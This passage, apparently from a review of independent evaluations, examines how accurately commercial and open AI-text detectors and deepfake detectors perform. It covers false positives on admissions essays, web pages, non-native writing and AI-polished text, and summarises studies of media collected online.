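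The corpus was also easier to classify than much of the text detectors are used on. The novels are all from before 2000, and few students write like that. The AI versions matched the originals in length but not in style. By a standard readability formula, the human Amazon reviews were at a seventh-grade level and the AI ones two to seven grades higher. One of the sample AI passages that Jabarian and Imas print is a chatbot's refusal to write a joke, which a detector should easily recognise. The four generators are now old, and a result on GPT-4.1 may not hold for newer models such as those in GPTZero's 2026 benchmark.

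*Synthetic Sources?* (2026), a study of the pages that AI search engines cite, includes a preliminary check of Pangram and GPTZero on 200 human texts from the public benchmark RAID and 200 texts by newer AI models. The AI texts were research abstracts, Wikipedia pages, Reddit posts and news articles. Both detectors labelled all 400 texts correctly. With only 200 human and 200 AI texts, the true error rates could still be as high as 1.5 percent, and the human texts had been public long enough for a vendor to train on them.

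Other testers have reported much lower accuracy. MercoPress' *New Research Raises Questions About the Accuracy of AI Detection Tools* (2026) describes a February 2026 experiment on 192 texts, in which Originality reached 69 percent accuracy and Turnitin 61 percent. This is weak evidence, since the article does not name the study and links to ZeroGPT, a detector vendor. Some of the texts combined human and AI writing, and both detectors struggled with those. Accuracy on such a set depends heavily on what the testers count as a correct answer for a mixed text. Jabarian and Imas left mixed texts out, so their results do not apply to cases like the lightly AI-edited abstracts on which Karr and colleagues tested Pangram and GPTZero.

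### Admissions essays from before ChatGPT

*AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* covers 7,462 applications to an American master's program in public policy over six admissions cycles. Each application has five essays of 250 to 500 words. The first three cycles closed too early for applicants to have made much use of ChatGPT, the last of them on December 1, 2022, one day after its release. Judging from the published standard errors, those three cycles contain roughly 4,000 applicants and 20,000 essays. The researchers ran the essays through GPTZero 3.9, which the company let them use for free, and Pangram 3.1.

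The table gives the lowest and highest yearly false positive rates. The last column counts an applicant as flagged if the detector flagged at least one of their essays.

| What counts as a flag | Essays flagged | Applicants flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPTZero: "AI", high confidence | 0.1–0.3% | 0.5–1.4% |
| GPTZero: "AI", any confidence | 0.3–0.4% | 1.3–1.8% |
| GPTZero: "AI" or "mixed", high confidence | 0.6–1.0% | 2.9–4.3% |
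| GPTZero: "AI" or "mixed", any confidence | 1.0–1.6% | 4.7–6.8% |
| Pangram: "AI" | 0.0–0.1% | 0.2–0.5% |
| Pangram: "AI" or "mixed" | 1.4–2.8% | 6.3–11.9% |

With the strict labels, both products performed roughly as their makers promise. An admissions office that acted only on Pangram's "AI" label would wrongly suspect two to five of every thousand honest applicants. If it also acted on "mixed", as a ban on all AI use, like this program's, would suggest, it would wrongly suspect between 63 and 119.

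Counting both labels, Pangram's false positive rate per essay is 9 to 18 times the 0.16 percent in the company's own figures for version 3.0. The labels in the two tests may not correspond exactly, and personal statements may be unusually polished. Some of the flags may be right, because AI writing tools existed before ChatGPT. Pangram's "mixed" flags rose in 2022, the last of the three cycles. But the researchers treat AI use in those years as negligible, and it seems unlikely to explain most of the difference in 2020.

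The two columns also show that false flags were spread across writers, at least in this group, rather than falling mostly on a few with a machine-like style. If flags fell on essays at random, a rate of 1.4 percent per essay would affect 6.8 percent of applicants who submit five. In 2020, under the broadest definition of a flag, both detectors had that rate per essay, and Pangram flagged 6.3 percent of applicants and GPTZero 6.4 percent. Nearly every flagged applicant had only one flagged essay, so an office that looked at all five could have noticed that the other four had passed.

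The researchers converted the essays from documents to plain text, then removed headers, essay questions and formatting marks. This changed the label of 1,015 essays across all six cycles, 865 of them from AI to non-AI. A teacher who uploads a file with the assignment question still in it may therefore get a different verdict from one who pastes in only the student's words.

The essays don't show how much AI writing the detectors missed, because nobody knows which applicants used AI. In the 2025 cycle, GPTZero gave its high-confidence "AI" label to at least one essay from 56.1 percent of applicants, while Pangram gave its "AI" label to at least one essay from 45.9 percent. False positives at the earlier rates are far too rare to explain the ten-point gap. Pangram may have missed AI essays that GPTZero caught, or it may have labeled some of them "mixed".

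### Web pages from before 2022

In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) set out to estimate how much of the web is AI-written, and needed the detectors' error rates to correct their counts. They sampled 5.1 million pages dating from 2019 to August 2026 from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Thirty of the archive's 71 snapshots in that period are from before 2022, and the researchers treated AI flags on those pages as false positives.

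This study includes two Pangram detectors. One is an open model that anyone can download, built on a small version of Meta's Llama, and the other is Pangram 4, the paid product. Their results differ so much that quoting either as the result for "Pangram" would mislead readers about the other.

Visokay and colleagues set the open model's threshold so that it would flag 1 percent of human text in a benchmark. On real web pages from before 2022, it flagged 4.5 percent of English pages and 28.5 percent of pages that combined English with another language. The rate varied by type of site, from 2.2 percent on .edu pages to 5.2 percent on .com pages. Errors clustered within websites, which suggests that the model reacted to page templates as well as prose.

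Binoculars, an open zero-shot detector not made by Pangram, had a lower false positive rate on English pages, 3.0 percent. It flagged 6.9 percent of the shortest pages and 1.3 percent of the longest, while Pangram's open model did worst on long pages. Because the two detectors work differently, their false positives overlapped about as often as chance would predict. Of 1.77 million older pages containing English, both flagged 5,278, or 0.3 percent, against 5,422 expected if the errors were independent. Agreement between two unrelated detectors is therefore better evidence than one flag, but less so if they share training data or methods, as two products from the same company may.

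Pangram 4 is priced by the word, so Visokay and colleagues ran it on a random subsample of 20,100 older pages, cut to 750 words each. They counted both "AI" and "mixed" verdicts as flags, and Pangram 4 flagged two pages. The open model had flagged 1,593 of the same pages, none of which Pangram 4 flagged.

Two errors in 20,100 almost exactly matches the rate of one in 10,000 that Pangram advertises, though allowing for chance, the true rate could be as high as one in 3,200. The result also fits the company's own test, which produced 41 flags in a million English web samples. At that rate, about one flag would be expected here. The FineWeb samples in the company's test also come from Common Crawl, so the independent test comes close to repeating it. This is the strongest independent support covered so far for any text-detection vendor's false positive claim, but it applies to web pages. The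 "mixed" label, rarely wrong on these pages, was wrong on up to 2.8 percent of the admissions essays. Those essays went through an earlier version of Pangram, so either the newer version is better or personal essays are harder. No published test has run both versions on both kinds of text.

Older pages can't be used to measure how often a detector misses AI-written text, but Visokay and colleagues also tested Pangram 4 on 2,782 AI-written texts in eight languages other than English. It caught 70.8 percent, a miss rate of about 29 percent. Pangram's own card reports a miss rate of 1.24 percent across 18 languages. The two figures do not directly contradict each other, because the benchmark's AI texts came from models of around 2023 and the company's came from more recent ones. Still, a buyer with multilingual material has little reason to rely on Pangram's figure.

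### Writers working in a second language

The best-known finding against text detectors is that they often mistake the writing of non-native English speakers for AI text. In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (2023), Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven widely used detectors on 91 essays that Chinese students had written for the TOEFL, an English-language test, and on 88 essays by American eighth-graders. On average, the detectors flagged 61.3 percent of the TOEFL essays as AI-generated, compared with 5.1 percent of the American ones. All seven flagged the same 18 TOEFL essays.

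Those 18 essays had notably low perplexity, and Liang and colleagues tested whether this was why detectors flagged them by changing the texts. When they had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays, the detectors flagged far fewer of them, which means a student could lower the risk of a false accusation by using ChatGPT. When they had ChatGPT simplify the wording of the American essays, the detectors flagged more.

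The 61 percent is an average across seven detectors of that time. One was OpenAI's GPT-2 detector, probably the same open model that flagged most of the ordinary human passages in the test by Jabarian and Imas. Besides native language, the two groups of essays differed in their writers' ages, their topics and their purposes.

In *Different Time, Different Language*, Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický (2026) repeated the comparison in Czech. They measured entropy, the average unpredictability of each word fragment to a language model, which rises and falls with perplexity. They found the same pattern as Liang in his English essays, with the TOEFL essays averaging 2.50 and the American ones 2.99. In Czech the pattern reversed, with 450 essays by foreign learners averaging 3.48 and 450 by Czech schoolchildren averaging 3.19. They explain this by two opposing effects. A limited vocabulary makes text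 more predictable, while grammatical mistakes make it less so, and Czech's many word endings give learners more chances to make mistakes.

Tests of three kinds of detector, including a commercial one, found no systematic bias against non-native writers. The simplest detector, which looks only at which words a text contains, wrongly flagged 8.7 percent of the learners' essays and 6.2 percent of the schoolchildren's, a difference that chance could explain. Among more advanced writers, it flagged 24.1 percent of the essays in both groups, but with only 29 essays in each, the test could easily have missed a moderate gap. The same detector flagged 80 percent of Czech thesis abstracts from 2020 and 2021. It had been trained mostly on news and magazines, and the unfamiliar genre reduced its accuracy far more than the writer's native language did.

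Detectors also had trouble with academic writing in *Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026), the largest study of non-native authors. The study used 135,389 manuscripts from Wordvice, an editing company that employs one of the researchers, each in the non-native author's original version and in a version that a native speaker had edited. The author and content are the same in both versions, so any change in a detector's score comes from the language. The researchers tested 13 open detectors and no commercial ones.

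On manuscripts from before ChatGPT, the false positive rates of the 13 detectors ranged from 0 to 100 percent. Four simple detectors that look at how predictable each word is flagged practically everything, which suggests that their default thresholds do not suit academic prose. Binoculars flagged almost nothing, though it flagged 3 percent of English web pages at the threshold that Visokay and colleagues set. Editing by a native speaker did not reliably lower the false positive rate. It cut MAGE's rate from 16.7 to 7.6 percent but raised Fast-DetectGPT's from 25.2 to 31.6 percent. The study included no manuscripts by native speakers, so it shows that style affects the verdict but does not measure a gap between native and non-native authors.

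The evidence on English writing for the commercial products that schools use now is thinner but more reassuring. The admissions study found no sign of higher false positive rates for international applicants or for those who submitted TOEFL or IELTS scores. However, this finding appears in a footnote without the rates, and applicants to a competitive American master's program probably write better English than most learners. The 91 non-native essays that Pangram passed in its own test match Liang's TOEFL set in number and may be the same texts. If so, they had been public for about three years, and any vendor could have trained on them.

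Turnitin responded to Liang's study with its own figures. According to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated*, the company reported a significant difference between native and non-native writers only in texts shorter than 300 words, the minimum length it recommends. This is a vendor's finding about its own product, but buyers can check how the detector handles short texts. A language teacher who sets a 200-word exercise is working in the range where Turnitin found a gap, with the students most likely to be affected.

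## Text detectors tested on writing that people and AI produced together

Most of the tests so far used texts that a person or a machine wrote alone, but much real writing falls in between. Pangram cites an OpenAI study in which two thirds of writing requests to ChatGPT were to change text the user had supplied. If a detector flags an essay that a student wrote and a chatbot corrected for grammar, one tester may count that as a correct detection and another as a false positive. Accuracy on such writing therefore depends on what the tester chose to call AI-written.

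### Competing definitions

Dycke, Sakharova and colleagues (2026), in *'Your AI Text is not Mine'*, compare seven definitions of AI text, five from the research literature and two of their own. To see how much the choice of definition matters, they had 99 people write in an editor that logged every edit and chatbot request. In each session, a participant wrote one text alone and three with a chatbot's help. After the researchers discarded texts with long pasted passages, 362 remained. On average, about half the words in a text came from the AI, and the text switched between human and AI wording 23 times.

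They then ran GPTZero and Pangram on the texts and scored the verdicts under five of the definitions. Each cell gives the false positive rate, followed by the F1 score.

| What counts as AI-written | Pangram | GPTZero |
|---|---|---|
| A document with at least half its words from AI | 15.5%; 0.93 | 11.5%; 0.91 |
| A sentence with at least half its words from AI | 33.5%; 0.85 | 18.1%; 0.87 |
| Wording that does not appear in a collection of human texts | 41.9%; 0.74 | 37.1%; 0.73 |
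| An AI sentence that answers the question or supplies a key idea | 56.1%; 0.44 | 50.0%; 0.45 |
| An AI sentence from any request except polishing | 60.1%; 0.25 | 54.3%; 0.26 |

One of the two remaining definitions is based on a fixed number of switches between human and AI passages, and the other on wording unlike the author's earlier work. The researchers could not score the commercial products on the first definition and had too few texts per person to apply the second.

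For the three definitions based on sentences, the detectors' output stayed the same and only the labels counted as correct changed. If a definition allows polishing, a sentence that a chatbot polished counts as human, and flagging it is an error. A detector processes only the finished sentence, not the writer's request to the chatbot.

Pangram's 15.5 percent false positive rate covers documents written partly by AI as well as purely human ones. Dycke and colleagues counted every verdict other than "human" as AI, so a "mixed" verdict on a text that was 40 percent AI-written went down as a false positive, even though it was a fair description. The published F1 for a program that flags everything is 0.743, which is possible only if 214 of the documents counted as AI-written and 148 as human. Pangram therefore flagged 23 of the 148, and GPTZero 17. Only 95 of the 148 came from people writing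 alone. The other 53 came from sessions with a chatbot and could account for every flag. The published scores also imply that Pangram missed about 7 of the 214 mostly-AI documents and GPTZero about 22.

Public benchmarks often rely on an unstated definition of AI text. Dycke and colleagues found that in the polished portion of DetectRL, one of the benchmarks on which Pangram reports results, every text is labeled "AI", including some in which none of the final wording came from a chatbot. When they varied the share of AI words needed for that label from 10 to 50 percent, the F1 score of one simple open detector changed by as much as 0.8 on a single data set.

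### Polished abstracts

Karr and colleagues ran the most detailed test of AI editing on academic prose. They took 642 published English abstracts in chemistry, computer science, political science and theology, 306 from 2013 to 2015 and 336 from 2023 to 2025. Google's Gemini 3 Flash made three new versions of each by polishing the abstract without the article, polishing it with the full article, and writing a new abstract from the article. The researchers scored all the abstracts with Pangram 3.2 and GPTZero and counted a score of 0.5 or more as a flag.

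| Share flagged | Pangram, 2013–15 | Pangram, 2023–25 | GPTZero, 2013–15 | GPTZero, 2023–25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original abstract | 0% | 14.9% | 0% | 8.9% |
| Polished, abstract only | 64.4% | 80.1% | 37.6% | 48.5% |
| Polished, with the article | 80.1% | 82.1% | 45.4% | 51.2% |
| Newly written from the article | 97.4% | 97.3% | 84.3% | 85.1% |

Neither detector flagged any of the 306 older original abstracts. By the rule of three, this supports a false positive rate below about 1 percent on such abstracts, consistent with the vendors' advertised rates.

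Karr and colleagues contrast the flags on recent originals with the vendors' claims of false positive rates under 1 percent, but acknowledge that those flags are not confirmed false positives, because nobody recorded which authors had used AI. Rates differed between fields, with Pangram flagging 2.1 percent of recent chemistry abstracts and 26.6 percent of theology abstracts. Karr and colleagues note that texts with longer words and more academic vocabulary tend to score higher, so the style of some fields might raise their scores. However, all 152 older abstracts in political science and theology passed, which is evidence against that explanation. Wider use of AI in those fields since 2022 seems a likelier cause, though it cannot be confirmed from these data.

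The paper calls the first kind of polishing a light edit and treats these flags as the risk facing an author who uses AI within the rules. But the edits may not have been light, because the instructions asked Gemini to make the abstract "sound better and more human-like" and to change at least something, with no upper limit. Karr and colleagues say this is closer to light rewriting than to grammar correction. They offer two readings of the results. If polished abstracts are still the author's work, Pangram wrongly suspected 64 percent of the older authors. If they are now AI text, Pangram missed 36 percent of them. A university has to decide which reading its rules imply before it can say whether the detector did well.

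A label for partial assistance would have helped few of these authors. At least three quarters of the polished recent abstracts scored 0.937 or higher on Pangram, and any score of 0.75 or higher counts as "AI" under the bands the company published for version 3.3. Among the older polished abstracts, at least a quarter scored below 0.15 and at least a quarter scored at or very near 1.

### How much is a little polish?

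Almohaimeed, Almohaimeed and colleagues (2025), in *AI Text Detectors and the Misclassification of Slightly Polished Arabic Text*, tried to control the amount of editing. They collected 400 Arabic articles published by 2020 and asked ten AI models to polish each one by 10, 25, 50 and 75 percent. Originality.ai, the best commercial detector in their test, labeled 92 percent of the unedited articles as human. After a "10 percent" polish by Mistral or Gemma 3, it labeled only 12 percent as human.

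The models did not stick to 10 percent, however. The researchers report the overlap between original and polished text as a Jaccard similarity J, the number of distinct words that the two share divided by the number of distinct words in either. If a model swaps a fraction f of the words and keeps the length the same, then J = (1 − f)/(1 + f), so

f = (1 − J)/(1 + J)

The table applies this to some of the published averages for the 10 percent setting.

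| Polishing model | Overlap J | Words replaced (approx.) | Articles Originality.ai still passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.89 | 6% | 90% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.74 | 15% | 74% |
| GPT-4o | 0.67 | 20% | 23% |
| Llama 4 | 0.65 | 21% | 71% |
| Mistral | 0.65 | 21% | 12% |
| Gemma 3 | 0.45 | 38% | 12% |

Gemma's "slight" polish replaced more than a third of the words. Llama 4 and Mistral changed similar shares of the text, yet the detector passed 71 percent of the articles polished by one and 12 percent of those polished by the other. The choice of model seems to matter at least as much as the amount of polishing, perhaps because a detector learns some models' writing patterns better than others'. The estimates of f are rough, partly because Arabic attaches prefixes to words, so a small grammatical change can count as a new word.

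The commercial results come from only 100 of the articles, which the researchers pasted in by hand. That sample is large enough to show that a fall from 92 to 12 percent is not due to chance. But Originality.ai's published results for the 10 and 25 percent settings are identical for all ten polishing models, even though the texts differed, so one of the two columns may have been copied by mistake.

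Editing can also make AI-written text harder to detect. *Does It Appear Less AI-Generated?* (Zheng, 2026) tested four open detectors on AI-written Chinese passages rewritten to different degrees, and all four missed most of the passages that were rewritten most heavily.

### Labels between "human" and "AI"

Vendors have responded by adding labels. Pangram 3.1 splits a document into windows and gives each one a score and one of four labels: human-written, lightly AI-assisted, moderately AI-assisted or AI-generated (Pangram, 2026). GPTZero has a "mixed" category and a separate one for polished text.

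Pangram's labels rest on a method called EditLens, which the company has released in an open version. It starts from pairs of texts, a human original and an AI-edited copy, and turns each text into a list of numbers that represents its content. The cosine distance d between the two lists measures how far the edit moved the text. As *SnapJudge* sets out the procedure, the degree of editing is 0 if d is below 0.03, 1 if d is above 0.15, and

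(d − 0.03)/0.12

in between. A customer's document arrives without its original, so the software has to estimate the distance from a draft it has never seen. "Lightly AI-assisted" is therefore a guess about how much a text has changed. It says nothing about whether the ideas were the writer's own.

On four collections of edited text, *SnapJudge* reports an average rank correlation of 0.65 between EditLens scores and the measured degree of editing, where 1 would mean a perfect ordering. The paper's own detector, trained only on purely human and purely AI passages, did equally well. *MixDetect* (2026), which marks AI edits word by word, did somewhat better than EditLens on texts polished to different degrees, but its correlation was still only 0.58. The task may be hard partly because AI-edited text lacks a recognisable overall style. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but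 AI Editors Do Not* (2026) found such a style in text that AI writes from scratch but not in text that AI edits, though edited passages use "notably" 27 times as often as human ones.

Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026), in *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, tested the labels that detectors show customers. Several scientific conferences let reviewers use AI to polish a review but not to write it, so they need a detector that can tell polished reviews from AI-written ones. The researchers took 3,499 reviews from 2017 or earlier and had chatbots produce versions with different amounts of human input. For the polished versions, they told the chatbot to preserve the content and discarded any that were more than 25 percent longer than the original.

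Pangram 3.0 labelled none of the untouched human reviews "AI" or "mixed", and GPTZero labelled 1 percent of them "AI". On the harder set, which used five chatbots and varied prompts, Pangram labelled 3.1 percent of the polished reviews "AI", about 22 percent "mixed" and 74.7 percent "human". GPTZero labelled 3.4 percent "AI", about 86 percent "mixed" and only 10.5 percent "human". If a conference banned all AI use, GPTZero would catch most polished reviews, while Pangram would miss three quarters of them. Both would wrongly label about one polished review in thirty "AI" if polishing were allowed. Saha and colleagues consider that far too many for a conference like NeurIPS, which had more than 75,000 reviews in 2025.

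These rates are much lower than in Karr and colleagues' study, where Pangram flagged 64 percent of polished abstracts. The wording of the request probably explains part of the gap. When Saha and colleagues attached the paper under review, left out the instruction to preserve content or allowed a generous length, chatbots added points of their own, and Pangram labelled around a fifth of the results "AI". A reviewer who asked only for polishing could easily end up with such a result without noticing.

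The "mixed" label worked worst where a person supplied the judgments and the AI supplied the prose. Saha and colleagues extracted the key points from human reviews and had chatbots expand them to about four times the length. Pangram labelled 92.6 percent of the expanded reviews "AI" and 5.8 percent "mixed". Saha and colleagues therefore doubt Pangram's widely reported claim that 21 percent of reviews for the ICLR 2026 conference were fully AI-generated, since some of those reviewers may have written the substance themselves. Pangram could fairly reply that AI did write nearly every sentence. The two sides define "AI-generated" differently, and a conference chair cannot tell from the label which definition applies.

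A detector has more text to judge in a long document. NeurIPS rejected 178 submissions to its 2026 position-paper track, 18.4 percent of the total, after Pangram flagged a large share of their text windows. Saha and colleagues point out that their result need not contradict this decision. If a polished paper has 20 windows and each has a 3.1 percent chance of being wrongly labeled "AI", the chance that ten or more are wrong is under one in a billion. This calculation assumes that the errors are independent, but they may not be, because an author's writing habits recur throughout a paper.

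It looks possible to separate AI-polished text from AI-generated text more accurately. A later version of the *SnapJudge* detector, which reads images of pages and has a category for AI-polished text, labelled 0.4 percent of the harder polished reviews "AI-generated" while still catching 96.5 percent of the AI-written ones. The researchers also ran two sister detectors, which have the same categories but read plain text or typesetting code, on recent scientific preprints. These detectors labelled at most 1.1 percent of passages polished in any month, but up to 31.1 percent AI-generated. The researchers had not expected this. They suggest that people now use AI for much more than polishing, but real editing may also look different from the output of the single rewriting prompt they used to train the category. Their public demonstration now counts polished text as human.

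Thai of Pangram says in *Meet Pangram 3.3* that the company is still improving how it handles co-written documents and wants users to understand the difference between "lightly" and "moderately" assisted. *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026) reports that the model card for Pangram 4.1 puts AI translations out of scope, so the labels offer little guidance on an essay that a student drafts in Portuguese and translates into English with AI.

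Many users also discard the distinctions when they publish results. *Synthetic Sources?* used the confidence scores to record 14 of the 17 articles that Pangram called "mixed" as AI and the other 3 as human. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (2026) treats a book as containing "substantial" AI text if more than a quarter of its windows carry any label other than human-written. A novel written entirely by a chatbot would meet that test, and so would one in which a chatbot lightly edited every third page.

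### After a rewriting tool

Karr and colleagues also ran every abstract through Undetectable AI, a commercial humanizer. Before this, Pangram flagged 81 percent of Gemini's versions of the older abstracts and 87 percent of its versions of the recent ones. Afterwards, Pangram flagged 1.5 percent of the older group and 3.4 percent of the recent group, and GPTZero flagged about 4 percent of each. Karr and colleagues conclude that honest editing now carries a higher risk of punishment than deliberate evasion. They did not check whether the rewritten abstracts kept their meaning, so some may have been useless to someone trying to evade detection.

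Pangram did much better in other tests. Jabarian and Imas found that it missed at most 5 percent of AI passages in any genre after a different humanizer, StealthGPT, had rewritten them. Saha and colleagues tested fully AI-written reviews rewritten with Undetectable AI, the humanizer Karr and colleagues had used. Pangram labelled 44.6 percent of the results "AI" and 48.2 percent "mixed", so only about 7 percent passed as human. How the studies counted "mixed" verdicts cannot explain the difference, because Pangram's average score on the rewritten abstracts was below 0.04. The abstracts were shorter than the reviews, and the studies used different versions of Pangram and perhaps of the humanizer, but no one has tested which of these differences mattered.

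The same humanizer can backfire on an honest reviewer who uses it as a precaution. GPTZero labelled 3 percent of the AI-polished human reviews "AI" before rewriting and 65.6 percent afterwards, which would have made an accusation far more likely. Pangram's rate rose only from 3.0 to 3.6 percent. The Decoder reported that Pangram would keep version 3 available only until September 30, 2026, and none of these studies tested that version's successor on rewritten text.

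## Deepfake detectors tested on media that circulated online

Researchers usually test image, video and voice detectors on fakes they made themselves, so they know which files are fake. Newsrooms and platforms receive files that users have cropped, captioned and re-uploaded, fakes from unknown generators, and genuine footage that looks suspicious. In-the-wild collections, which testers gather from media that circulated online, include all of these, so they are the strongest check on claims about how well a detector works in real use.

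The weakness of these tests is that the files come without a record of their origin, so someone has to decide afterwards which are fake. An analyst can trace a genuine photograph to a news agency or identify a fake by a hand with six fingers. A flawless fake from an unknown source may offer no such clue, and testers usually drop files they cannot label. The remaining fakes are ones people could identify, and those may also be easier for detectors to catch.

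### Deepfake-Eval-2024

*Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest test of this kind. The researchers collected files from TrueMedia.org, a non-profit website where journalists and fact-checkers, and later the general public, could submit media they suspected of being AI-made. They added posts from X that users had flagged as possibly manipulated. The files came from 88 websites and include 52 languages, though about 79 percent are in English. The researchers removed images and videos that did not show a realistic human face.

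| | Videos | Audio recordings | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 1,072 | 1,110 | 767 |
| Fake | 964 | 710 | 1,208 |
| Total length | 45.1 hours | 56.5 hours | – |

Three experienced labellers and four machine-learning interns labelled the files. They searched for the original source and consulted fact-checkers such as Snopes. If that failed, they looked for signs of AI, such as waxy skin or merged fingers, and dropped any file they still could not classify. The team's leader then rechecked about a tenth of the labels and disagreed with 6.6 percent of those on videos, 7.9 percent on audio and 9 percent on images. Most of these disagreements were about whether a file should count as "unknown". The leader changed "real" to "fake" or the reverse in at most 2.1 percent of cases, so labelling mistakes probably explain only a small part of the detectors' errors.

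Chandra and colleagues first ran nine open-source detectors, three for each medium. The detectors had AUCs between 0.87 and 1.00 on the data sets their developers had used, but between 0.43 and 0.63 on the new collection. The paper reports that AUC fell by an average of 50 percent for video, 48 percent for audio and 45 percent for images. An AUC of 0.5 is chance level, so a detector that starts near 1 and loses half its AUC can no longer tell real from fake. The published AUCs match the reported falls for audio and images but give a fall of about 41 percent for video, where one detector still did somewhat better than chance and the other two did not. One audio detector labelled every clip fake.

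The researchers also tested 22 commercial models from seven companies: Hive, Reality Defender, Pindrop, AI or Not, Hiya, Fraunhofer and Sensity AI. They used the versions available in December 2024, and none of the vendors saw the test data beforehand. Because each query cost money, they ran all 22 models on part of the collection and only the best three for each medium on the full collection. Their contracts with the vendors prevented them from saying which company got which score.

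| Best commercial detector | Accuracy | AUC | Fakes missed | Real items flagged (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 78% | 0.79 | 23% | 21% |
| Audio | 89% | 0.93 | 16% | 7% |
| Images, by accuracy | 86% | 0.88 | 21% | 4% |
| Images, by AUC | 82% | 0.90 | 29% | 1% |

There are two rows for images because the paper's main text presents the detector with the higher AUC as the best, while its appendix ranks the more accurate one first. The last column does not appear in the paper but follows from the figures that do. With F fake and R real items,

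FPR = (F/R) × recall × (1 − precision) / precision

For the more accurate image detector, recall was 0.79 and precision 0.97, which gives 1,208/767 × 0.79 × 0.03/0.97, or about 4 percent.

No commercial model reached 90 percent accuracy. AI or Not, which now advertises 98.9 percent on images, was one of the seven vendors, so its December 2024 models must have scored below 90 percent, whichever row of the results was theirs. The advertised figure is for a later version and a different data set.

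The image detectors were more reliable when they flagged an image than when they passed one. When the more accurate one flagged an image, it was right 97 percent of the time, but about a quarter of the images it passed were fake. The best video detector was wrong about roughly one file in five in both directions. The third-best video model reached 59 percent accuracy, only six points more than a program that calls every video real.

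### Which way the collection leans

Chandra and colleagues made several choices that probably raised the commercial scores. They left a file out of a detector's score when the detector could not process it, for example because the file was too long or showed a face in too few frames. They do not say how many files each detector skipped. They also picked the top models partly on files that then counted towards the final score, so luck may have raised those models' results. The other 13 models have no published scores, and a customer who chose a vendor at random in 2024 should have expected worse results than those in the table.

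The audio labels favoured commercial detectors more directly. Some recordings had no traceable source, and a skilled impersonator can sound like a voice clone. The labellers called such a recording fake only if it had audible signs of synthesis and at least two commercial detectors gave it a high score. A clone that the detectors missed therefore could not be labelled fake this way. Chandra and colleagues acknowledge that this is a likely reason for the strong audio results, but they do not report how many labels depended on the detectors' scores.

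The collection was also harder than ordinary material because people sent files to TrueMedia.org when they could not judge them by eye, so even the genuine ones tend to look odd. The false positive rate on everyday holiday photographs is probably lower than the one in the table. The collection is a fair sample for a fact-checking desk, which also sees mainly doubtful files, but it is too hard to represent the files on a platform that scans every upload.

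Chandra and colleagues also argue that a good detector should be at least 90 percent accurate, because the labellers disagreed on fewer than 10 percent of files. But two labellers can make the same mistake, so agreement does not establish accuracy. The labellers could also search the web for the original, while a detector had only the file.

### What retraining recovered

Chandra and colleagues retrained all nine open-source detectors on 60 percent of the collection and tested them on the other 40 percent to see whether training on this kind of material would improve them.

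| Medium | AUC before | AUC after |
|---|---|---|
| Audio | 0.43–0.58 | 0.88–0.92 |
| Video | 0.50–0.63 | 0.56–0.82 |
| Images | 0.52–0.56 | 0.55–0.56 |

The best retrained audio detector reached 86 percent accuracy, compared with 89 percent for the best commercial one, and the best retrained video detector reached 75 percent, compared with 78. Chandra and colleagues conclude that the vendors' advantage may come mainly from their training data. Retraining hardly helped the image detectors, perhaps because there were too few images. The paper's main text lists one image detector at 0.73 after retraining, but the appendix gives 0.55. Only the lower figure fits the average gain of 4.5 percent that the researchers report.

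These gains would probably be smaller in real use, because the training and test files came from the same sources and the same year. The collection includes near-copies, such as two crops of one video, which could have ended up in both the training and test sets. The audio detectors may also have learned to imitate the commercial detectors that helped label the recordings.

Even after retraining, accuracy was about 17 points lower on videos in which only some of the faces were fake, and 35 points lower when the manipulation was somewhere other than a face. Anyone making a fake can add background music, and many do. Such music lowered the accuracy of the audio detectors by 18 points and raised their miss rate by 26 points.

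### A 2026 detector on the 2024 files

The collection also allows a rough comparison between the commercial detectors of 2024 and a newer one. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (Miyachi and Uys, July 2026), by two employees of the detection company BitMind, reports how the April 2026 version of their product performed on it. BitMind builds its detectors through an ongoing competition that rewards some participants for fakes that fool the current detectors and others for detectors that catch them.

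On the 1,975 images, it had an AUC of 0.915 and an accuracy of 85.8 percent, about the same as the best commercial detectors sixteen months earlier. On 814 of the videos, its AUC was 0.822, slightly above the 0.79 of the best 2024 model, but its accuracy was lower, at 73 percent. It caught 224 of the 385 fakes and wrongly flagged 59 of the 429 real videos.

Miyachi and Uys also report that the detector caught 58 percent of the fake images and 24 percent of the fake videos when its false positive rate was capped at 1 percent. Few vendors report results at that setting. If one in a hundred videos on a platform were fake, about four out of five videos the detector flagged at that setting would be real.

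BitMind was testing its own product, so any bias should have worked in its favour. Researchers have been able to request the collection since 2025, and BitMind continuously scrapes a large body of training material, so some of the test files may have leaked into training. Miyachi and Uys checked several other test sets for overlap with their training data but do not list this one. Any leak would have raised the scores, which makes the lack of progress more telling.

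BitMind's detector improved on newer fakes. On a fixed test set that included clips from recent video generators such as Sora 2 and Veo 3.1, its AUC rose from 0.864 for the November 2025 version to 0.936 for the April 2026 version. The later version had trained on other clips from the same families of generators. Regular retraining seems to help a vendor keep up with new generators, but it has not made the compressed and partly edited videos from 2024 easy to detect.

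### Political deepfakes

The Political Deepfakes Incident Database contains politically significant images and videos that people shared on social media from 2018 onwards and that were fake or alleged to be fake. In *Fit for Purpose?*, a Purdue University study, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2025) ran 232 of the images through nine commercial image detectors and 173 of the videos through three commercial video detectors in September 2025.

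Ten hired annotators without special expertise first judged every file by eye, without searching the web. Researchers who specialise in political deepfakes then rechecked every file that fewer than eight annotators had called fake, and every file that anyone had called real. The "fake" label covered Photoshopped pictures, memes and cartoons as well as AI-generated media. A detector built to find traces of AI could therefore be marked wrong for not flagging an ordinary Photoshop edit, even though its answer was correct by its vendor's definition.

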